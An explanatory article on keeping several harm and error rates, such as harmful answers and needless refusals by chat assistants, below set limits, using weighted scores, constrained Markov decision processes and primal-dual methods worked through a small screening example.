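# Keeping several harm and error rates below their limits in a deployed learning system

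## What it means to keep several harm limits at once

A deployed learning system makes a long series of decisions, and it can go wrong in more than one way. A chat assistant can help someone make a poison, or it can turn away a nurse who asks about drug doses. A face-recognition lock can open for a stranger or stay shut for its owner. The people responsible for these systems often set a limit on how frequently each kind of error may occur. Meeting all the limits at once is difficult because the easiest way to make one error rarer is usually to commit more of another. Control theory, game theory, statistics and machine learning all have methods for keeping every error rate below its limit over a long run of decisions, including when someone is trying to push the rates above their limits.

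Biometric login is one case where the limits are numerical. A system that recognises faces or fingerprints compares a new measurement with a stored one and accepts the user if the match is close enough to pass a threshold. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, require that such a system accept an impostor at most once in 10,000 attempts, and that it meet this limit for every demographic group. They also recommend that it fail to recognise the rightful user less than 5% of the time. A single fixed threshold has to meet all these limits, because NIST considers it infeasible to change the threshold for each group. Making the threshold stricter reduces the number of impostors accepted but increases the number of rightful users rejected. Designers usually choose a stricter threshold, since a rightful user can try again or log in another way.

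Developers of language models publish similar pairs of figures, but as measurements rather than limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports results in seven languages for harmful prompts and for sensitive but harmless ones. When testers accessed the model directly, with no standing instructions, it facilitated the harm on 5.33% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, standing instructions about safety lowered the first rate to 0.47% and raised the second to 0.34%. Both tests used the same model, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

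### The basic terms

A *loss vector* lists the losses that one decision causes, with one entry for each kind of harm or error. The biometric lock needs a separate entry for each demographic group's false acceptances, and additional entries for false rejections. A *limit* is the highest value allowed for one entry, counted over time in a stated way.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action from what the system has seen. A *stationary policy* uses only the current state or input. NIST's fixed threshold makes the lock's policy stationary because the same measurement always gets the same answer, however many errors have accumulated. An *adaptive policy* can also use past losses and observations. Companies often make these adaptations by hand. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, with deliberately cautious safeguards that sometimes caught harmless requests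 and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the staff who make such changes count as part of the system, its policy is adaptive but changes slowly.

An *opponent* is whatever produces the inputs and losses, and we assume it can choose the ones that are worst for the system. It may be an attacker or an unplanned shift in the user population. NIST's figure of 1 in 10,000 does not cover such an opponent. It applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who do not try to imitate the owner, and NIST warns that it does not account for active impersonation.

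A *guarantee* is a vector of upper bounds that a policy keeps whatever the opponent does. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses* (Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand, 2016) gives the formal definition used here. In each round the system and the opponent choose their actions simultaneously, so the opponent may know the system's probabilities but not which action it will randomly choose. Each entry of a policy's guarantee is the largest expected total that any opponent can cause in that entry of the loss vector, with the worst opponent found separately for each entry. The guarantee is cautious because the opponent who does the most damage on one entry may do none on another.

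The *Pareto frontier* consists of the guarantees in which no bound can go down without another going up. Measured losses can be compared in the same way. Neither of the two results for Claude Fable 5.1, (5.33%, 0%) and (0.47%, 0.34%), is better than the other in both entries. The slightly older Claude Opus 5 scored (1.46%, 0.47%) on claude.ai, which is worse in both entries than Fable 5.1 on the same site. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra uses "Pareto" in this sense when it reports a "Pareto improvement" over the company's previous model in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. None of these figures is a guarantee, because they describe performance on a particular set of prompts and an opponent can send others.

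### The screening example

A small artificial case makes the differences between guarantees easy to compute. Requests arrive one at a time, each either harmful or harmless, and the system answers or refuses each one. The first entry of the loss vector counts harmful requests answered, and the second counts harmless requests refused.

| | Answer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
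| Harmless request | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The system cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones when it decides. (If it could, it would refuse exactly the harmful ones and lose nothing.) The requests might be, for example, those that are still ambiguous after a good classifier has sorted out the clear cases. The system can choose only the probability p of refusing.

Let q be the share of harmful requests. A request is harmful and gets an answer with probability q(1 − p), and it is harmless and meets a refusal with probability p(1 − q). The expected loss vector is therefore

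(q(1 − p), p(1 − q)).

Suppose that q is known and that both entries must stay under the same limit. As p rises, the first entry falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting q − qp = p − pq gives p = q, and both entries then equal q(1 − q), which is the lowest possible shared limit. This limit is 0.09 at q = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 0.5, so an even mix of requests is the hardest to screen.

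The limits need not be equal. With q = 0.1, raising p from 0 to 1 moves the expected losses along a straight line from (0.1, 0), where the system answers everything, to (0, 0.9), where it refuses everything. The system can reach any point on this line but none below it.

The losses here are shares of all requests, so they cannot be compared directly with published rates that use a different denominator. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the harm entry is only 0.09, yet the system answers nine out of ten harmful requests. Anthropic's 5.33% is a share of harmful prompts alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on filters that guard a language model against misuse, reports refusals on 0.05% of production traffic, which includes both harmful and harmless requests. If the screening example counted each error as a share of its own kind of request, the error rates would be 1 − p for harmful requests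 and p for harmless ones, and the lowest limit that both rates could meet would be 0.5 for every q.

The limits are harder to keep when an opponent controls the mix of requests. Suppose a stationary policy refuses with probability p. The opponent can send only harmful requests, which gives an expected loss of (1 − p, 0) per request, or only harmless ones, which gives (0, p). The policy can therefore guarantee only (1 − p, p), and the best equal bounds are 0.5 each, at p = 0.5. If the mix were fixed and the system knew it in advance, it could keep each expected loss to at most 0.25. Much of the theory concerns how far a policy with memory can narrow this gap.

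### Four ways to count a loss over time

A limit of 0.25 on harmful answers is ambiguous without a rule for combining losses over a run of decisions. The limit can apply to the expected loss across all possible outcomes, to the average loss over the run that actually happens, or to every single decision. It can also apply to a discounted sum, in which the weight on losses is multiplied each round by a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1.

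Take four harmful requests in a row and a policy that refuses each with probability 0.75. The expected loss per request is 0.25, so the policy passes the test in expected value. Here are two of the runs it can produce, with 1 for a harmful request answered:

| Losses in order | Plain average | Discounted average, β = 0.5 | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, passes | 0.53, fails | 1, fails |
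| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50, fails | 0.20, passes | 1, fails |

The discounted column weights the four losses by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and divides by the sum of the weights, which puts it on the same scale as the plain average. A run with one early harm breaks the discounted limit but meets the limit on the plain average, while a run with two late harms does the reverse. In about 26% of all runs, this policy answers two or more of the four requests and so breaks the limit on the actual average, even though it meets the limit in expectation.

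If the system tosses a separate coin for each request, any excess in its average loss shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Suppose instead that it tosses one biased coin at the start, with a 0.25 chance of answering every request and a 0.75 chance of refusing every request. If the requests are all harmful, its expected loss is still 0.25 per request, but its actual average is either 1 or 0, however long the run. A limit that applies only to the expected total from the start allows this because it averages runs with high losses and runs with low ones. It also allows high losses late in a run if the early losses are low. Gan and Mandal (2026) address this weakness in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They require that, after every history the policy can reach, the expected discounted loss over the rest of the run stays within a bound for the current state. Under a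 bound equivalent to 0.25 per request, the one-coin policy fails as soon as it has answered its first request, because it will then answer all the others.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven variants that researchers use when they train systems by reward under safety limits. Some limit an expected value, and others set limits that must hold with certainty, which is usually safer but usually reduces performance somewhat. They also show how to turn a limit on a discounted total that must hold with certainty into a limit on each decision. The system keeps a remaining budget, which starts at the limit. After each round it subtracts the loss and divides by β, and it may take an action only if the loss fits within what is left. With no discounting and a budget of one harmful answer in four requests, the run 1, 0, 0,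 0 uses the whole budget on the first request, and the system has to refuse from then on. The run 0, 0, 1, 1 is cut off before its last step. Because the limit on each decision depends on past losses, a policy needs some memory to apply it.

Another variant in the survey limits the probability that any harm ever happens. This probability cannot exceed the expected number of harms, so keeping the expected number below 0.1 also keeps the probability below 0.1. The reverse does not hold. For example, a policy that receives 100 harmful requests might have a 0.1 chance of answering them all and a 0.9 chance of refusing them all. Its probability of any harm is 0.1, but its expected number of harms is 10. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a well-chosen limit on cumulative cost can imply the limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent.

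The per-decision test is the strictest of the four. In the screening example, no policy can guarantee that both losses stay below 1 on every decision, because either action may turn out to be wrong.

### Two aims and five approaches

Some operators want only to stay within the limits, while others also want the system to be as useful as possible. The second aim is standard in the research that Wachi and colleagues survey, where the task is to maximise expected reward subject to a safety constraint. OpenAI similarly describes the "safe-completions" training of its GPT-5 models as maximising helpfulness within the constraints of its safety policy.

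In the screening example, suppose both limits are 0.25 in expected value. When q = 0.5, only a refusal probability of p = 0.5 meets both limits, so there is nothing left to optimise. When q = 0.1, any p from 0 to about 0.28 meets them. A policy at the top of that range refuses more than a quarter of the harmless requests, while one at the bottom refuses none. Proving that a method meets its limits therefore does not by itself show how useful the system will be.

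There are five main approaches. A developer can combine the harms into one weighted score and minimise it, or choose one fixed policy that meets every limit in expectation. A third approach is for the system to correct course using its running averages. This relies on a 1956 theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem concerns targets that no single step can be sure to hit but that the average can approach. A fourth approach is to set thresholds on held-out data (examples kept aside from training) and adjust them in use, and a fifth is to require every decision to respect the limits. The approaches differ in whether the policy needs memory, what an opponent can prevent, how much weight later losses carry, and which losses the system observes. The weight on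 later losses matters because discounting changes which guarantees are possible. Observation matters because the system may never learn whether a request it refused was harmful.

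## Adding all harms into one weighted score

The simplest way to handle several harms is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. If a policy has expected losses L₁ and L₂, its score is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, with nonnegative weights, and the developer looks for the policy with the lowest score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertainty, describes linear weighting as by far the most popular way to reduce several objectives to one.

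### The case for weights

A weighted score lets developers use existing training methods. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward is a single number at each step. A developer who wants to discourage two harms can subtract their weighted sum from the reward and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which values a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. The equation needs a score that adds up over steps, as a weighted sum does. Most other ways of combining harms don't produce such a score, which is why *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) describes nonlinear scores as difficult to use in reinforcement learning.

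Weights also make the trade-off explicit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a search agent trained with a reward equal to the quality of its answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times its progress in finding relevant documents, also from 0 to 1. The progress bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The researchers also tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs to see how each would change the rankings. Anyone who disagrees with 0.25 can test another weight the same way.

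The mathematical argument for weights is a theorem that every point on the Pareto frontier of a convex set minimises some weighted sum of the losses. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The achievable expected losses form a convex set whenever the system can randomise between policies, because choosing between two policies at random gives expected losses on the line segment between theirs.

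To prove this for two losses, take a frontier point v and let D be the set of all vectors that are lower than v in both entries. No achievable vector lies in D, since it would beat v on both losses. D and the achievable set are both convex and share no point, so some straight line separates them. Write the line as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = c, with the achievable set on the side where the sum is at least c and D on the side where it is at most c. Neither weight can be negative, because D extends without end to the left and downwards. If w₁ were negative, for example, points of D far enough to the left would have sums above c. Points of D also come as close to v as we like, so the sum at v is at most c. But v is achievable, so its sum is also at least c. The sum at v is therefore exactly c, and no achievable vector has a lower one. Mathematicians call this a *supporting line* because it touches the achievable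 set at v and leaves the whole set on one side.

The converse is nearly true. *Stochastic Approximation in convex multiobjective optimization* (2023) states that a policy with the lowest weighted sum of losses is at least weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every loss. If all the weights are positive, the policy is on the Pareto frontier.

### No weights work in the screening example

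Suppose 40% of requests are harmful, so q = 0.4, and both limits are 0.25. A policy that refuses with probability p has expected losses (0.4(1 − p), 0.6p). It meets the harm limit if p is at least 0.375 and the refusal limit if p is at most about 0.417, so any p in this range meets both.

The weighted score is

w₁ · 0.4(1 − p) + w₂ · 0.6p = 0.4w₁ + (0.6w₂ − 0.4w₁)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end unless w₁ is 1.5 times w₂, which makes the line flat.

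| w₁ divided by w₂ | Best p | Expected losses | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 0 | (0.4, 0) | No |
| Exactly 1.5 | Every p ties | Anything from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.6) | Only for p from 0.375 to 0.417 |
| Above 1.5 | 1 | (0, 0.6) | No |

No choice of weights makes an acceptable policy the only minimiser. At a ratio of 1.5, the acceptable policies tie with answering everything and refusing everything, because the supporting line at p = 0.4 runs along the entire frontier. A developer who trained with exactly this ratio would get whichever tied policy the algorithm reached. The theorem guarantees that each frontier point is a minimiser for some weights, but it doesn't guarantee the unique minimiser that the developer needs.

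Csaba Szepesvári calls the general mistake the "scalarization fallacy" in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). When a system maximises a single expected reward, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic, meaning it never randomises. If every deterministic policy breaks a limit or does worse than a randomised one, no weighted reward can single out the right policy. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two costs, in which an even mix of two actions is Pareto optimal but no deterministic policy achieves its costs.

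The jump from one extreme to the other is also typical. With weights w and 1 − w, the best score in the screening example is the smaller of 0.4w and 0.6(1 − w), which rises linearly until w = 0.6 and then falls linearly. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is piecewise linear in the weights for the type of decision process it studies. The best policy can switch abruptly where two linear pieces meet, even though the best score changes gradually with the weights.

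A ban on randomisation makes the problem worse, and Szepesvári notes that operators may want one because random decisions are hard to explain and account for. Suppose the system can also give a partial answer, with a loss of 0.6 on a harmful request and 0.41 on a harmless one. Giving a partial answer to every request has expected losses of (0.24, 0.246), which meets both limits. It scores better than answering everything only if w₁ is more than about 1.54 times w₂, and better than refusing everything only if w₁ is less than about 1.48 times w₂. No weights satisfy both conditions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives another example, a choice among several options in which linear weights fail to find all the Pareto-optimal ones.

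That paper recommends Tchebycheff scoring, which scores a policy by its largest loss after weighting. In its simplest form, this means minimising the larger of 0.4(1 − p) and 0.6p, which gives p = 0.4 and losses of (0.24, 0.24). A developer can therefore use a single score to pick an acceptable policy if the score is not a weighted sum. However, the score is no longer a sum of scores for individual requests. If the developer instead took the larger loss on each request and averaged the results, every error of either kind would count as 1. The average would be 0.4 + 0.2p, which is lowest when the system answers everything.

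### The difference between a price and a limit

In a weighted score, a decrease in one harm can offset an increase in another. With equal weights, answering everything scores 0.40 and refusing with probability 0.4 scores 0.48. Answering everything gets the better, lower score even though its harm rate is far above the limit of 0.25, because it produces no wrongful refusals. Enforcing the limit separately prevents this trade-off. Under NIST's rule for biometric locks, for example, a low rate of false acceptances in one demographic group cannot make up for a high rate in another.

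With fixed weights, a small change in the inputs can also cause a large change in the error rates. Suppose a harmful answer has twice the weight of a wrongful refusal, and a fraction q of requests is harmful. Answering everything scores 2q and refusing everything scores 1 − q, so the two policies tie when q is one third. At q = 0.33 the best policy answers everything, which gives a harmful answer rate of 0.33 and no wrongful refusals. At q = 0.34 it refuses everything, which gives no harmful answers and a wrongful refusal rate of 0.66. Refusing each request with probability 0.3 would have met both limits of 0.25 in either case.

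This jump is the right response if the weights are true costs. For example, a company that loses $2 on each harmful answer and $1 on each wrongful refusal, and cares about nothing else, should switch policies at q = 1/3. Limits are suitable when the harms fall on different people or a regulator has fixed the rates.

*Introducing PyBlackwell*, a post about a software library, reports a small simulation in which a system chose among three policies while an opponent picked the more damaging of two contexts each round. Average helpfulness and average safety both had to reach 0.45. The simulation was run with 21 different weights on helpfulness, between 0 and 1. With weights up to 0.40, the system settled on a cautious policy and ended near 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.42 for safety. With weights of 0.45 or more, it settled on a fast but unsafe policy and ended near 0.86 for helpfulness and 0.03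 for safety. No weight met both requirements, but a method that mixed the policies did. The simulation is deliberately simple, and the opponent looked only one step ahead, but the results show the same two plateaus as the screening example.

### Penalties that start at the limit

Defenders of a single score can reply that a penalty need not apply to every harm. It can apply only to the part above the limit. Suppose the aim is to refuse as few harmless requests as possible while keeping the harm entry at or below 0.25, again with q = 0.4. The developer minimises

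0.6p + κ · max(0, 0.4(1 − p) − 0.25),

where κ is a fixed penalty coefficient. While p is below 0.375, raising it by 0.01 adds 0.006 to refusals and takes 0.004κ off the penalty. If κ is above 1.5, this is worth doing until p reaches 0.375. Beyond that point there is no penalty left to save, so the minimum is exactly the policy with the fewest refusals that the limit allows. An ordinary weight above 1.5 would have pushed p all the way to 1.

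The threshold of 1.5 is the limit's *multiplier*, the coefficient at which the best policy just meets the limit. Here it equals the number of extra wrongful refusals needed to prevent one more harmful answer. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that any fixed coefficient above the multiplier gives exactly the same best policies as the problem with the limit, provided that the objective is concave, the limited quantity is convex, and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to several limits, with a coefficient at least as large as the largest multiplier. A coefficient strictly above it is safer, since in the screening example every p from 0 to 0.375 gives the same score when the coefficient is exactly 1.5.

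The developer has to know roughly how large the multiplier can get. In the screening example, it is (1 − q)/q whenever the harm limit forces some refusals. It stays below 3 with a limit of 0.25, so a coefficient of 3 works for every known q, but it can come close to 99 with a limit of 0.01. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds that the necessary penalty size also depends on discounting and on how the system's actions change its situation, and warns that very large penalties can make the system explore poorly during training. *CSPO* (2026) adds that such penalties can make training noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

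The sharp corner at the limit also matters. If the developer squares the excess to make the penalty smoother, the best policy in the screening example exceeds the limit by 0.75/κ once κ is at least 5. This excess is 0.075 at κ = 10 and 0.0075 at κ = 100, and no finite κ brings it to zero. *CSPO* states more generally that smooth penalties typically match the limit exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

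An exact penalty is also less convenient than a weight, because it has to apply to the average loss. If the developer penalized the excess on each request instead, every harmful answer would exceed 0.25 by 0.75 and add 0.75κ to the penalized loss. This is equivalent to an ordinary weight on harm, so the best policy would again be one of the extremes.

Another reply is to keep weighted sums but retune the weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a rule that raises the weight on a requirement after the system falls short of it and lowers the weight after the system exceeds it. In the screening example, the best policy would then alternate between answering everything and refusing everything. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues make use of this alternation in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*. Their algorithm changes the weights each round,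 finds a good policy for them by ordinary reinforcement learning, and keeps all the policies it finds. The final system picks one of these policies at random at the start of each episode. If 40% of them refuse everything, the expected losses are (0.24, 0.24). The researchers prove that the mixture's expected losses approach the acceptable region whenever some mixture can reach it. In a long episode, though, each run still breaks one of the two limits, as with the one-coin policy.

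Szepesvári accepts that retuned weights can work. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that training under constraints is, in practice, linear weighting with weights that change during training. This is a reasonable case for using weighted sums in training, but not for keeping the weights fixed, because the rule that changes the weights enforces the limits.

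### Is a single reward enough?

A broader version of this disagreement is whether one number can express everything an intelligent system should pursue. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory, planning and social skill, and they think a rich environment would lead an artificial system to develop the same range of abilities. They define reward as a single number and say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases do not usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

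Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are more general, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. They point out that linear weights miss policies on inward-curving parts of the frontier, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities in which no gain on a lower priority makes up for a loss on a higher one. A system that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and can explain which trade-off led to a bad outcome. They also argue that unrestricted maximisation of one reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues had imagined a system that builds tools, and even a corporation, to collect round pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

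The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities would emerge from pursuing a reward. They distinguish this in a footnote from the older *reward hypothesis*, that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Harm limits are relevant to the older claim. The argument about inward curves is weaker for a system that can randomise, because its frontier is convex, but the ties in the screening example are still a problem for such a system.

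Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express some goals. The класс of problems they study includes ones with constraints. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact conditions on preferences under which a single reward suffices. One condition is independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option C.

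They show that a goal with a limit can break this condition, and this can happen in the screening example too. Suppose the operator wants as few refusals as possible with harm at most 0.25, and q = 0.4. Refusing with probability 0.5 gives (0.2, 0.3), which is acceptable, while refusing with probability 0.2 gives (0.32, 0.12), which is not, so the operator prefers the first policy. Now mix each policy half and half with refusing everything. The mixtures give (0.1, 0.45) and (0.16, 0.36), which are both acceptable, and the operator now prefers the one containing the second policy because it refuses less. No fixed reward for individual outcomes can reproduce this reversal, because the expected reward of a mixture is always the average of the expected rewards of its parts. An operator who has to meet a regulator's limit on an expected rate has this kind of goal, even if one considers it irrational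 for violating the axioms.

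## Choosing one fixed policy that meets every limit in expectation

A developer who does not want to trade one harm against another can treat each limit as a separate requirement and look for the best policy that meets them all. The usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, and its classic source is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Routledge, the publisher, describes the book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

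The model has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The system starts in state s with probability μ(s). If it takes action a in state s, it earns a reward r(s, a), incurs costs c₁(s, a), c₂(s, a) and so on, and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The costs are the entries of the loss vector, and cost k has limit ℓₖ. The aim is to maximize the expected discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted value of each cost within its limit. Multiplying the discounted sums by 1 − β turns them into weighted averages of the per-round values.

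Limits make the search harder because the best action in one state depends on how much of each limit the policy uses up in other states. The Bellman equation alone cannot account for this, so researchers usually rewrite the problem as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later rounds discounted:

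x(s, a) = (1 − β) Σₜ βᵗ · Pr(state s and action a in round t).

These shares add up to 1. A policy's expected discounted cost is the sum of x(s, a)c(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward and costs. A developer can therefore search over shares instead of policies. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, gives the programme in a form equivalent to this one: maximise Σ x(s, a)r(s, a), subject to

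- Σ x(s, a)cₖ(s, a) ≤ ℓₖ for every limit k,
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − β)μ(s′) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a)x(s, a) for every state s′,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The second line is a balance condition, which requires the time spent in a state to come either from runs that start there or from transitions into it. Once a solver has found the best shares, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). In states that the policy never visits, any action will do.

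The screening example has only one state, because all requests look alike to the system and its decisions do not affect what arrives next. The balance condition therefore only requires the shares of answers and refusals to add up to 1. Suppose that q = 0.4 and the operator wants as few wrongful refusals as possible, with harm at most 0.25. The programme is to minimise 0.6·x(refuse) subject to 0.4·x(answer) ≤ 0.25. The limit caps the share of answers at 0.625, so the system refuses with probability p = 0.375 and its wrongful refusal rate is 0.225. Adding a limit of 0.25 on wrongful refusals would not change the solution, which already meets it.

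The multiplier for the harm limit is 1.5, which is also the threshold for an exact penalty. It is the rate at which refusals fall if the operator loosens the limit. Raising the harm limit from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers p to 0.35 and the refusal rate to 0.21, a drop of 0.015 in refusals for an extra 0.01 of harm.

### Why memory does not help in the standard case

The division step always produces a stationary policy. In the standard discounted case, the programme does not miss better solutions as a result, because stationary policies can reach every occupancy measure that policies with memory can. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a short proof.

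Take any policy, with or without memory, and let x be its occupancy measure. Write x(s) for the total share of time in state s, and define a stationary policy π′ by the division rule, π′(a | s) = x(s, a)/x(s). The original policy satisfies the balance condition, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the policy chose that action. Substituting x(s, a) = x(s)π′(a | s) gives

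x(s′) = (1 − β)μ(s′) + β Σₛ x(s)P′(s′ | s),

where P′(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π′. The time that π′ itself spends in each state satisfies the same equations. They have only one solution when β is below 1: the difference between two solutions would have to equal β times a redistributed copy of itself, and redistribution cannot increase its total size. The two policies therefore spend the same time in each state, and by construction they divide it among the actions in the same way.

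For example, suppose a user stays after every answer but leaves for good after a refusal, and β = 0.5. The system tosses one fair coin at the start and then either answers everything or refuses the first request. The user is present for all of the discounted time under the answering policy, but only half of it under the refusing policy. Averaged over the coin, the shares are 0.5 for answering, 0.25 for refusing and 0.25 for the time after the user has left. The stationary policy that matches these shares refuses each request with probability 0.25/0.75, or one third. This is less than one half because the user is present for less time under the refusing policy.

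The match holds only for expected values. The one-coin policy has the same occupancy measure as a policy that tosses a separate coin for each request, although their individual runs differ. The proof also assumes fixed transition probabilities and the same discount factor for every cost. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the result to countably infinite state and action sets, where the linear programme has infinitely many variables, so solving it requires a finite approximation.

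### How much randomness the limits require

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) explains that its corners correspond to the deterministic stationary policies. A linear programme over this polytope always has an optimal solution at a corner, so without limits some deterministic policy is optimal. A limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along the cut. Each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, so it corresponds to a mixture of two deterministic policies.

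With K limits, some optimal stationary policy uses at most K more actions, counted over all states, than a deterministic policy would. A system with thousands of states and three limits therefore needs to randomise in at most three states. The operator can also achieve the optimum by mixing at most K + 1 deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues show that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

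In the screening example, suppose that a classifier sorts the requests into two equal groups. In the low-risk group 20% are harmful and in the high-risk group 60%, so the overall share is still 0.4. Refusing the whole high-risk group lowers the harm rate by 0.3 and adds 0.2 to the wrongful refusal rate. Refusing the whole low-risk group lowers the harm rate by only 0.1 and adds 0.4 to the wrongful refusal rate. The harm rate must fall by 0.15 to meet the limit of 0.25, so the best policy refuses half the high-risk requests at random and answers all the low-risk ones. It randomises in one state, as the bound for one limit allows. The classifier reduces the wrongful refusal rate from 0.225 to 0.1.

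Overlapping limits require less randomness than their number suggests. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) study a scheduler that decides which sensor may transmit, with a limit on each sensor's transmissions and another on the total. Because the total is the sum of the individual counts, a scheduler for K sensors needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies, even though there are K + 1 limits. In their numerical example, the total budget of 0.5 transmissions per time slot fell between the frequencies that the best deterministic policies produced, so the optimal scheduler had to randomise. The same reasoning applies to an operator who limits three categories of harm and also their sum.

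Some operators prefer a deterministic policy, but finding one that meets the limits can be very difficult. Szepesvári's post proves that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large cases. The proof takes a known NP-hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and encodes it as a search for such a policy.

The same post gives an example where the best policy depends on where runs start. There are two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose expected value must be at least 0. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns +1 on both. If 75% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. Runs that start on the left then have an expected second reward of −1/3,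 and runs that start on the right bring the overall average up to 0. An operator who wants the limit to hold for each kind of user therefore needs a separate limit for each kind.

### Finding the policy by adjusting multipliers

Many systems have too many states for a solver to list, or transition probabilities that the developer does not know. A common alternative to the linear programme is the *primal-dual method*, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. Write R(π) for a policy's expected reward and Cₖ(π) for its expected cost k. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, use a version with these steps:

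1. Set every multiplier λₖ to 0.
2. Find the policy πₜ that maximises R(π) − Σₖ λₖCₖ(π). This is an ordinary problem with a single reward, r − Σₖ λₖcₖ.
3. Replace each λₖ by λₖ + η(Cₖ(πₜ) − ℓₖ), where η is a step size. If the result is below 0 or above a chosen ceiling U, move it to the nearer end of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The output is a mixture: draw one of the T policies at random, each with equal probability, and use it.

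In the screening example with q = 0.4, step 2 answers everything when λ is below 1.5 and refuses everything when λ is above 1.5. Answering everything exceeds the harm limit by 0.15, and refusing everything stays 0.25 below it. With η = 0.8, λ therefore rises by 0.12 after a round of answering and falls by 0.20 after a round of refusing. It starts at 0, and the first 13 policies all answer everything. After that it repeats a cycle of eight rounds:

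| Round | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| Policy | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Answer |

Three of the eight policies, a share of 0.375, refuse everything. Over the cycle, the average harm is 0.25 and the average refusal rate is 0.225, the same as in the linear programme. The 13 opening rounds raise the overall average, but their effect fades, and after 813 rounds the mixture's expected harm is about 0.2524.

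Every excess raises the multiplier λ by η times its size. As long as λ does not reach the ceiling, the total excess over T rounds is therefore at most the final λ divided by η. The average excess is then at most λ/(ηT), which shrinks as T grows if λ stays bounded.

### Slack and Slater's condition

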